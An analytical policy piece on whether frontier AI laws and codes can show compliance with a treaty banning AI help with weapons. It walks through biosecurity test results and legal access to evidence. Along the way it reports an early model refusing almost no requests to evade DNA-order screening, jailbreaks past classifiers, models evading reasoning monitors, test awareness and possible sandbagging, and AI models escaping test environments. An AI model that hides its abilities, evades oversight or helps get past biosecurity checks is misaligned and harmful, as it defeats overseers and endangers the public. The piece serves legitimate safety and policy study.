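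In the card for Mythos 5.1, the version before 5.2, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was at CB-1 but below CB-2, based on automated tests and assessments run by people. For CB-2, Anthropic compares the model with scarce specialists because it considers their talent the main limit on developing new weapons. The company released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards it had used before.

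When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it was already less sure of this verdict, calling its finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model below CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold, can therefore still give significant help to a capable group, and a treaty reviewer (an official who checks another state's compliance) would be wrong to read "below CB-2" as "no meaningful help".

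Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for developing novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes to the company's policy. There may be good scientific reasons for the update, but a reviewer who compares verdicts from different months has to check whether the model improved, the threshold changed or both.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because people with harmful aims can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Fable still refused work in sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology.

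If the original filters blocked 1,000 questions in an hour, the new ones would block about 150. Most of the other 850 were presumably harmless, such as students' questions about cell division. The change could easily have made the model more useful without making it more dangerous, but checking that requires knowing how many of the 850 were harmful. The system card written at launch can't include that number, because the company introduced the new filters two months later.

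### OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of biological tests for the High threshold and another for Critical. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company concluded that the model was High for biological and chemical risk. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, notes that the model's results fell slightly on the High tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical tests. He doubts that the model is Critical, but he is not confident.

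SecureBio, an outside biosecurity non-profit, also tested the model before release. It received several versions, including one without biological safeguards and others with the full protections that customers would get. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. The main results come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

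| What SecureBio tested | Comparison | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Answering hard questions about virology laboratory work | Experts with PhD-level training: 21.6% | About 61% |
| Rebuilding published biological AI tools from the scientific papers | The published tools' own results | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task |
| Ability to get past the checks on DNA orders, without safeguards | GPT-6 Astra: 72.8% | 69.8% |
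| Refusing to help get past those checks, with outside filters off | Earlier test versions: 100% | 2.1% at first, 100% after a fix |
| Refusing the same requests with full safeguards | None given | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's virology score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than the help a customer could get from it. The score is almost three times the experts' score and about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra did somewhat better than its predecessor on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

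OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs separate classifiers that can block a conversation. SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting past DNA screening. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request on the test, even without the classifiers.

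Customers would not have encountered the problem directly, because the classifiers blocked every request throughout. But a user might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards, or OpenAI might turn them off for customers it trusts. In either case, the model's training would be the main protection left.

Other biological tests were exploratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI asked the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another tested whether it could invent new methods in computational biology. An outside company, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model could carry out alone, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. These tests may give early warning of new abilities,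 but none measures whether a person with the model gets further in a real laboratory than a person without it.

### What a treaty reviewer could conclude

A reviewer could fairly conclude from the GPT-6.2 evidence that the model has extensive knowledge of virology, that an independent group tested it, and that the group found a weakness that OpenAI fixed, as measured by that test, before release. This is much better evidence than a company's assurance that it takes weapons risk seriously. It is also more than SB 53 guarantees, because the law doesn't require outside testing.

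The reviewer could not conclude that the model lets a novice build a weapon. The virology test resembles an exam, and people who know the right answers can still fail at the lab work, which may be why AI help made so little difference in the 2026 laboratory trial. SecureBio's tests cover only biology, so they are not evidence about chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

The reviewer also could not conclude that the safeguards never fail. If a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule (3 divided by 300). At that rate, 10,000 similar requests from the public would produce about 100 dangerous answers. Real attackers also keep changing their requests until something works, so their success rate may be much higher than in a fixed test. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had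 become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

The quick repair raises a similar doubt. OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse this kind of help in general, or it may only have fixed the model's answers to questions like SecureBio's. New questions would help show which. SecureBio had little time for more work, because it delivered its final report five working days after receiving the updated versions. The whole assessment took 15 working days, while 20 are suitable for most tests under the EU Code.

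### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes all these results harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz worries that such models may be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. The slight fall in the biological scores might reflect sandbagging or ordinary variation between models.

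Sandbagging casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones. A model can't answer hard virology questions correctly without having the knowledge or finding a shortcut. SecureBio tried to rule out shortcuts with a revised version of its virology test, and GPT-6.2 Astra again scored about 61%. That score is therefore good evidence that the model has at least this much ability. Low scores are much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may either lack the ability or be hiding it.

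For refusals the problem is reversed. A model may refuse more often when a request looks like a test than when it comes from a real customer, so a perfect refusal rate from the model alone could overstate how often it would refuse in real use. The result with full safeguards is less exposed to this problem because separate classifiers, not the model, blocked the requests. A reviewer should therefore give the classifiers' result more weight than the repaired model's refusals, although a jailbreak might still get past either.

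Developers study this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on metagaming (a model's reasoning about how its testers will judge it) during both evaluation and training. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". That statement is in a chapter on models acting against people's intentions, not on weapons. Monitoring real use after release would be a useful check because it shows how a model responds to people who aren't testing it.

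### How good are the reports?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared spring 2025 model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a reporting standard called STREAM. The three reports were among the most detailed available, but all had gaps. The reviewers found that the reports did not give adequate examples of test questions or enough detail about how testers had tried to bring out a model's abilities.

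Without sample questions, an outsider can't tell whether a test is hard or relevant to weapons. But published questions could give attackers ideas, and later models might learn the answers in training. The EU Code avoids much of this problem by having developers send random samples to the AI Office in private. The review predates the duties in SB 53, so it describes voluntary practice and provides a baseline for judging whether the law has improved that practice.

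Companies also revise their reports after publication. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) added a note that it had updated some alignment evaluations, with new results in an appendix. A week later it added information about agents built on the model. OpenAI logged both changes, which is good practice, but a reviewer would still need dated copies to know what the company had disclosed on the day of release.

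Ziosi and her co-writers say California still has to decide how much detail a framework needs. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models. Few people have the relevant expertise, and they move between companies and government. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

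### Alleged breaches of company frameworks

xAI had trouble with its framework before SB 53 applied. It published the final version in August 2025, about three months after a deadline it had set itself. Soon afterwards it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks companies' safety practices, had pointed out the violation.

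The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The framework required extra safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

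OpenAI denied any breach. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company argued that the extra safeguards apply only when a model has both high hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

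The critics answered both points. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already outperformed all others on tests of completing tasks without human help, and that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This last criticism is persuasive even if OpenAI's reading is right, because a company that explains its rule on the day it applies it gives nobody else a chance to object beforehand.

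A similar dispute could easily arise over weapons. Words such as "meaningfully help" and "novice" are more open to interpretation than "long-range autonomy", and the company that wrote them is the first to interpret them. A court could overrule the company, but only if the Attorney General brought a case. His office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law, and would not confirm or deny an investigation.

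### Enforcement and incident reports

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record of California suing or fining a developer under SB 53. The Attorney General's November suit against OpenAI relies on older laws. Nobody has publicly accused a developer of breaking SB 53 over its tests for CBRN weapons. In Europe, the AI Office has not imposed any fines.

There is also no public record, as of the same date, of a developer filing a critical safety incident report with Cal OES. Reports may still exist, because developers send them to the state rather than the public. Cal OES must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027. The state considered the best-known candidate, the Hugging Face attack, to fall below the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the attack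 a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping from closed test environments. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had announced nothing similar. They may have had no such incidents, or had some that no law required them to report.

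## Who may see the evidence these laws produce?

System cards are public, so foreign governments can read them. Far fewer people may lawfully read the full test results, incident reports and internal-use summaries. A state that cited one of these laws as proof of compliance with a weapons-assistance ban would have to show other countries that the law works, but in most cases its officials either don't hold the evidence or can't easily send it abroad.

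| Document | Who receives it | What the public sees | Where officials may send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and release report (US states) | Everyone, on the company's website | Everything except redactions | Anywhere |
| Internal-use summary (US states) | One state agency | Nothing | New York: "other governmental entities". California and Illinois: no recipient named |
| Critical safety incident report (US states) | One state agency, plus the Attorney General in Illinois | Anonymised annual figures | New York: "other governmental entities". California and Illinois: legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
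| Audit report (Illinois) | The company; the state gets a redacted copy | The redacted copy and a summary | Anywhere, once redacted |
| Framework and Model Report (EU Code) | The AI Office | A summary, if needed to manage the risk | Authorities outside the EU, under Article 78 |
| Serious incident report (EU Code) | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing by right | Authorities outside the EU, under Article 78 |

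### What companies may leave out

California and New York let a developer redact only what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If a developer tests whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, public safety could justify redacting the dangerous details, and the developer could call its testing methods a trade secret.

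The word "necessary" should limit what a company may remove. An Attorney General could argue in court that a company had removed too much, but would first need to see the removed text. Although the developer must keep that text for five years, under the AGORA copy of SB 53 no official has a right to read it on request, so the state would have to use its general powers, such as subpoenas.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have solved this problem. It required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The final text does not require this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's complaint that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate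 specificity". That is a weak reason to stop officials from reading a document the company has already written.

The redaction clauses cover only documents that a developer publishes, so a developer can't use them to black out parts of an incident report or an internal-use summary. It has little need to, because it writes the summary itself and can leave out the details.

### Reports that only officials see

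California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from its Public Records Act, the law that lets people request government documents. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and they said that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident."

The Attorney General and Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives incident reports, may pass those reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Both must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include any foreign government or international body.

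A court would probably treat the list of four recipients as complete, because legislators had little reason to name them if officials could send the reports to anyone. A lawyer could still argue that the list isn't complete, because an exemption from the Public Records Act only removes the duty to release a document and doesn't forbid officials to share it.

California can send incident reports to the federal government, which could then share them with another country if federal law allows, because SB 53 sets no conditions on what federal officials do with them. This route doesn't clearly cover internal-use summaries, which are missing from the list and which only staff with "a specific need to know" may read. The omission is serious for a weapons-assistance ban because those summaries may be the only documents the state holds about a dangerous model that the company has not released.

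In Illinois, incident reports can go to the same four kinds of recipient. The Illinois General Assembly text also exempts the auditor's working papers and any unredacted audit report that reaches the state. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years, but doesn't have to give the state a copy.

All three states will produce annual reports: California from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. They will contain anonymised, combined information about the incidents that officials have reviewed. New York and Illinois must also include any recommended changes to the law, and California's Attorney General must produce a separate annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures. These reports could show another country that incidents are reported and reviewed, but not whether a particular company tested a particular model. They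 may also have to be very vague to keep companies anonymous. If California received only one report in a year, about stolen model weights that led to an injury, most readers could probably identify the company from the news.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes an option for developers to switch to a qualifying federal standard, which could change who receives incident reports. New York would still get a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. California and Illinois might get none, because the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to them. That would weaken state oversight, but it would give the evidence to the federal government, which would have to answer to other treaty members.

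### Could New York send its reports abroad?

New York's reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to EconoTimes. DIGIT can choose to share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities". California requires its officials to consider the risks to trade secrets and national security, but for DIGIT this is optional.

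The New York State Senate text doesn't define "governmental entities", and a foreign ministry is governmental in the ordinary sense. New York's legislators copied most of California's law but replaced its list of recipients with this broader phrase, which suggests they wanted more freedom to share. DIGIT may also consider "legal or regulatory obligations" and the need to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities". The department supervises New York branches of foreign banks, so it is used to dealing with regulators abroad.

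The rest of the text, however, suggests that legislators did not expect DIGIT to share reports with foreign governments. Any report that DIGIT passes to another governmental entity is exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. That law applies only to public bodies in New York, so the exemption would not keep a report secret once it was sent to the Canadian or Japanese government. If legislators had expected such sharing, they would probably have required the recipient to keep the reports secret.

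The New York State Senate text also uses the phrase in its rules on disclosure statements, which require each large developer to name a contact for inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". The phrase probably means bodies with some authority over the company, such as the Attorney General, since it would be odd to require the contact to answer questions from every government in the world.

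*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential reports between US states. If so, the phrase extends beyond New York, which weakens the argument from the Freedom of Information Law. Sharing reports with another country would be legally harder, because the US Constitution restricts states' agreements with foreign powers and a court might object to a state office conducting its own arms control diplomacy.

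"Other governmental entities" probably includes federal agencies and other US states. It could include a foreign regulator, but that is doubtful. An international inspection body is even less likely to qualify because, although governments create it, it doesn't govern anyone. DIGIT's safest course would be to send the report to a federal agency and let that agency handle the foreign request.

New York may collect more evidence if it passes a proposed second version of the RAISE Act. The bill would give regulators more power to scrutinise how companies develop models and would require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

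### What the AI Office sees and may share

The EU's AI Office has much better access, because signatories of the Code give it their whole Framework and may redact the Model Report only where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least 10 years after releasing the model, and give it to the Office on request.

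The national security exception allows a foreign law to limit what European officials see. American law restricts information about nuclear weapons design, even if a private company produces it. US export controls also apply to sending some technical data abroad, including certain data on producing dangerous pathogens. A company could argue that these controls are national security laws too. The AI Office could then receive a report that is complete on hacking risks but has gaps on weapons.

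The Code has a similar limit for outside evaluators. Signatories must include any available reports from these evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. An evaluator who signed a strict confidentiality agreement before the test might therefore be unable to share the full findings with the AI Office.

The public sees less of this evidence, because signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

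Samwald and colleagues leave the handling of these files to Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security. But Article 78 doesn't keep everything inside the EU. Its fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under four conditions:

- the exchange is necessary
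- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements
- the recipient is a regulatory authority of a country outside the EU
- a confidentiality arrangement with that country guarantees adequate protection.

This is the only one of the current laws that expressly allows officials to send a company's confidential files to another country. The paragraph doesn't mention international organisations, so it would not clearly cover a treaty's inspection body. It also leaves the decision to the Commission, which may refuse even if a country meets all the conditions.

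### A request for proof

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU Code releases a model in March 2028. A year later, with no incident reported, Canada asks for proof that the company tested the model for biological weapons uplift before release.

| Law | What Canada could get | What it could not get |
|---|---|---|
| California | The published framework and release report | Full test results, which the state doesn't normally hold; the internal-use summary |
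| New York | The same published documents; possibly the internal-use summary | Full test results, unless DIGIT makes a rule requiring developers to file them |
| Illinois | The same published documents and the redacted audit report | The unredacted audit report and the auditor's papers |
| EU Act and Code | Any public summary; the Model Report, if Canada has a suitable confidentiality arrangement and the Commission agrees | The Model Report without such an arrangement; anything the company removed under national security law |
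| Order 14110, if still in force | Test results, if the President decided that secrecy was against the interest of national defence | Test results the company submitted in confidence, without that decision |

The last row reflects the Defense Production Act, which protects information that a company supplies in confidence but lets the President override that protection. The federal government, which also conducts foreign policy, would make that decision, so the United States could have answered Canada without involving any state.

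California's documents would probably show that, by the day of release, the company had said it had tested the model. But Canada would be relying on the company's account, and it's possible that no California official would have read the results.

If the company's framework had promised a biological uplift test, the Illinois audit could provide an independent check on whether the company ran it. Canada could read the result in the published report, unless the company had redacted that part. It couldn't count on the auditor for more, because the company may require the auditor to keep information confidential.

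The EU could give the best answer even without handing over the Model Report. An official who had read the results and the sample answers could confirm that the company ran the test, when it ran, and who carried it out. The Commission would still have to decide whether any of those facts were confidential, but they reveal much less than the report.

None of these laws stops the company from voluntarily showing Canada the results, although export controls might. The company might well agree if the results were reassuring, but it would have good reason to refuse if its model had done badly, which is when Canada would most need the evidence.

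### What secrecy protects

Publishing all of this evidence could help attackers. A full record of testing a model for biological weapons assistance may include the prompts that defeated its safeguards, difficult questions about pathogens and the model's correct answers. Anyone who obtained the record could copy those answers without using the model. A list of the steps where the model failed would also show an attacker which steps require other help.

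Much of what Canada wants is far less sensitive. The date of the test, the evaluator's name, the number of participants and the overall success rates wouldn't help anyone grow a virus, and companies already publish similar facts in system cards. A high score could show an attacker which model is most useful, but this risk is small if the company has already announced that the model needs special safeguards. Public safety therefore justifies withholding the questions and answers, but it rarely justifies withholding the fact that a test took place.

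Sharing this evidence with treaty members isn't automatically safe. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. A government with similar plans could request test results to learn from them, so any sharing system would have to protect the details from some of the states entitled to ask for them.

Governments faced a similar problem in 2011, when two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. American biosecurity advisers first asked journals to leave out the methods. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting then considered sharing the details only with people who needed them, but found that nobody could set up such a system quickly. Both groups eventually published their work. Countries that want to exchange AI test results would need to agree on a secure channel before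 the first urgent request.

A company could publish a cryptographic hash of the full test file on release day, which would make its records more trustworthy without revealing them. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it. If an inspector later read the file and the hash matched, the inspector would know that the company hadn't rewritten the results since release day. The hash wouldn't show that the test was good. None of these laws requires companies to publish a hash.

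The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fuller solution. Its confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to classify sensitive information and limit access to staff who need it, and provides for a commission to settle disputes over leaks. The US implementing act of 1998 exempts companies' confidential business information from public disclosure, but expressly lets the government share it with the OPCW and other treaty members under the annex's rules. A federal law implementing a weapons-assistance ban could do the same for AI test results and override any conflicting state secrecy rule.

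## Does a duty to assess and report amount to a prohibition?

If a state used a frontier AI law to implement a treaty banning AI weapons assistance, it would have to explain how a law that does not prohibit any such assistance fulfills its treaty obligation. Its best argument would be that the treaty requires it only to take reasonable care. Whether that argument succeeds depends mostly on how the ban is worded.

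### Duties of result and duties of care

An obligation of result requires a state to achieve a specified goal, while an obligation of conduct requires it to take suitable measures towards that goal. *Defining due diligence obligation of states in relation to climate change* explains that a state can meet an obligation of conduct even if its measures fail. Lawyers call the required level of effort "due diligence", which is roughly a duty of reasonable care.

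The usual example is a dispute over a pulp mill that Uruguay let a company build on the River Uruguay, part of its border with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required both countries to prevent pollution of the river by adopting appropriate rules and measures. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice (2010) rejected Argentina's argument that this was an obligation of result. It held that a duty to adopt and enforce rules is an obligation of conduct, so Uruguay had to act with due diligence.

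The Court then tolerated some failures. On one day in January 2008, the mill's waste water contained 13 milligrams per litre of certain chlorine compounds, more than double the limit of 6. The Court found no breach, because Argentina had not shown that this was more than an isolated episode. Phosphorus in the river also exceeded Uruguay's limit, but the mill added only about 15 of the 19,000 tonnes that entered the water each year. A court could similarly find that a state had met its duty of care to prevent weapons assistance even though one user got past a chatbot's filters.

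But the Court also required "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing the rules and monitoring private operators. Uruguay could show this because its environmental agency tested the water at 16 sites independently of the company. California has nothing comparable for AI models, because SB 53 gives no official the power to test them. A government that relied on SB 53 alone might therefore fail to meet even a duty of care. The EU would have a better case if the Commission used its powers to check what companies told it.

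The judgment also shows why a ban needs an agreed measure of uplift. The two countries' joint river commission had set no limit for phosphorus, so the Court judged the mill by Uruguay's domestic limits. If a weapons-assistance ban didn't define how much help was too much, a tribunal might likewise apply national law. In California, that would mean judging the company by the framework it wrote.

Uruguay breached its duties to cooperate with Argentina and the commission while the mill was being planned, but not its duty to protect the river, according to the International Court of Justice's press release *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a comment from the European Society of International Law, points out that the Court refused to treat a procedural failure as automatic proof that a state had failed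 to prevent harm. It finds the judgment ambiguous, because the Court elsewhere connected procedure with due diligence. Assessing and reporting are also procedural duties. Performing them can be evidence of care, but it doesn't fulfill a separate duty to prohibit.

Obligations of conduct and obligations of result can overlap. In its opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (2025) called the distinction useful but not "impermeable", and said that neither kind is automatically more onerous. An obligation of conduct can be demanding. In 2007 the Court treated the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct and found that Serbia had breached it.

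### How the wording of a ban changes the answer

Four invented versions of a ban show how much depends on the verb.

| What each state must do | Kind of duty | Would the existing laws be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to assess and report weapons risk | Result: the rule must exist | Mostly, for the developers and models they cover |
| Take appropriate measures to prevent AI weapons assistance | Care | The EU's might be; the US state laws probably not, because officials can check so little |
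| Prohibit AI weapons assistance | Result: the conduct must be unlawful | No |
| Ensure that no AI model ever gives weapons assistance | Result, if read literally | No, and perhaps no law could be |

A duty to prohibit is a duty of result, and the required result is a law. A state that promises to prohibit chemical weapons must have a statute against them, but it doesn't break its promise whenever someone violates that statute. The last version in the table is far stricter, because a single dangerous answer from an AI model would put the state in breach. A tribunal might read "ensure" as only a duty of care, but negotiators would be unwise to rely on that.

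The Biological Weapons Convention requires states to "prohibit and prevent", which combines the second and third versions. Frontier AI laws could help a state meet the duty to prevent, but they do little to meet the duty to prohibit.

Negotiators could also copy the river treaty's clause forbidding each country to weaken its technical requirements against water pollution or reduce its penalties. New York cut the maximum fine in its RAISE Act from $30 million to $3 million before the law took effect. A similar clause in a weapons-assistance ban would forbid such a cut after a country joined.

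### The case that these laws would suffice

Supporters of using the existing laws can point out that a company's framework binds it. If all the large developers promised in their frameworks never to release a model that gave novices meaningful help with a nerve agent, breaking that promise would violate California law. For those companies, the effect would be close to a ban, but any of them could remove the restriction by changing its framework.

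The European rules support the argument better. Signatories of the Code must define their risk tiers in advance. Henry Papadatos points out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that this leaves them less room to decide at the last minute that a dangerous result is tolerable. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must not proceed, which amounts to a conditional prohibition, although a voluntary one.

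Treaties also often let each state choose how to comply. The river treaty let each country set its own limits on industrial waste, and the chemical weapons treaty allows many forms of national law. A government could therefore argue that two laws together implement the ban. Ordinary criminal law would forbid people to deliberately help build weapons, and the frontier AI law would reduce the risk that a company's model helped without anyone intending it. This argument is reasonable if the ban requires "appropriate measures", but it fails if the ban covers the assistance itself, because unintended assistance would still be lawful.

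### Is transparency a substitute?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the fullest critique of SB 53 along these lines in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025). The group calls the law a good first step on transparency, but argues that it lacks a systematic way to verify compliance, a minimum standard for companies' promises, an agency that can update the rules, and emergency powers. SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use.

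The group adds that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, but a company could address each one by saying that it does little about it. New York's requirement for detail would make such a framework longer without reducing the risks.

Some of the critique is out of date, because Illinois has since required annual audits, which will provide some of the missing verification. The position on standards has worsened, because New York has dropped the RAISE Act clause that would have forbidden unreasonably risky releases. The group had held up the act as a better model because of that clause.

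*What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, defends SB 53 on other grounds. It argues that the law makes companies' voluntary commitments legally binding, so careful developers don't lose out to careless ones. It also contrasts California's public disclosures with the EU's, which go privately to a regulator. Jessica Newman, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley quoted in the release, expects the published information to reveal signs of threats in time. These are real advantages. For example, a foreign government can read a public framework without asking permission.

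The same release says that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". That assurance may have helped the bill pass, but it would make it harder for a government to present the law as a weapons ban.

Both sides cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the work. Wiener's office stresses the report's principle of "trust but verify" and says SB 53 follows its recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes its warning that "[t]ransparency alone is insufficient". The report gives the example of tobacco companies distorting public understanding of their products despite the evidence, and concludes that someone independent has to validate an industry's claims.

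The report takes no position on any particular bill. It supports the critics on verification, but independent checks of a company's statements still don't set rules for what its model may do.

The best argument for starting with transparency is that nobody can enforce a ban on "meaningful help" without a reliable way to measure help, and disclosure shows governments which measurements work. This is a good reason to pass a transparency law first, but not to count one as a prohibition. SB 53's defenders have mostly praised it for being milder than a prohibition.

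### Three ways to close the distance

A legislature could add a prohibition to its frontier AI law, have a public authority set a standard for releasing models, or pass a separate criminal law and use the frontier AI law to detect violations. The table compares these designs on the seven tests for an implementing law.

| Test | Forbidden act in the existing law | Release standard set by a public authority | Separate criminal law |
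|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Met | Met if a model that fails may not be released | Met |
| Persons bound | Only developers the law already covers | Only developers the law already covers, unless extended | Can cover everyone, including nationals abroad |
| Models covered | Only those above the threshold | Can include specialised biology models | Can cover any model |
| Penalties | Fines | Fines | Prison and fines |
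| Detection | Company reports, plus audits in Illinois | Tests before release | Good only for models the frontier AI law covers |
| Power to inspect | In the EU, but not in the US states | Met if the authority can test models | Police searches, but no routine inspection |
| Durability | Good, but Congress could override a state law | Officials could weaken the standard | Good |

### Adding a forbidden act

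The simplest amendment would forbid developers from letting anyone use a model that they know, or should know, gives meaningful help in making or using a CBRN weapon. The existing reports, audits and penalties would then support a prohibition. In the EU, legislators could add this conduct to the practices banned by Article 5 of the AI Act, which carry the highest maximum fines.

An amendment that used only the present US definitions would have the same gaps. The law would still not cover a biology model trained with 10^24 operations, or a start-up with too little revenue if the new rule applied only to large developers. A $1 million fine would also be a weak penalty for the most serious offence in the statute.

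A ban could seriously hinder legitimate research, because a cautious company would refuse far more than the law required. Under a legal ban with a vague definition of "meaningful", Anthropic might never have relaxed the broad biology filters it launched Claude Fable 5 with. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting companies serve verified laboratories under separate rules, as Anthropic already does with its Mythos models. Developers of open-weight models would have a harder time, since they can't verify who downloads the weights or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

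Americans for Responsible Innovation supports this general kind of duty, while the campaign for AI red lines wants outright prohibitions. The governors of California and New York have rejected bans on unreasonably risky releases. Open-source developers would probably object as well. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics attacked SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to fully shut down their models as technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source work.

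### A release standard set by a public authority

Under the second design, the legislature would forbid the release of any model that failed a standard written by an expert agency. Companies would no longer decide how much weapons risk is acceptable.

Papadatos offers aviation as a model for setting risk limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. He concedes that such limits would be hard to set for every AI risk, because the methods for managing those risks are still immature.

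Compliance with a numerical limit could be hard to demonstrate. Suppose the agency allowed a model to give a dangerous answer to at most 1 in 100,000 requests for weapons help. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need to run about 300,000 varied test requests with no failures. A computer could send that many in a day, but someone with the right expertise would have to check the scoring. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, so a low failure rate in tests is a poorer guide to the future than an aircraft's safety record. A standard would probably have to combine a refusal rate with a limit on uplift and testing by skilled human attackers.

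The FRONTIER Act would move closer to a prohibition by having licensed verifiers judge the largest developers' safeguards. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into the statute. But an unfavourable verdict would not itself prevent a release, so the bill would still need a clause banning release after such a verdict.

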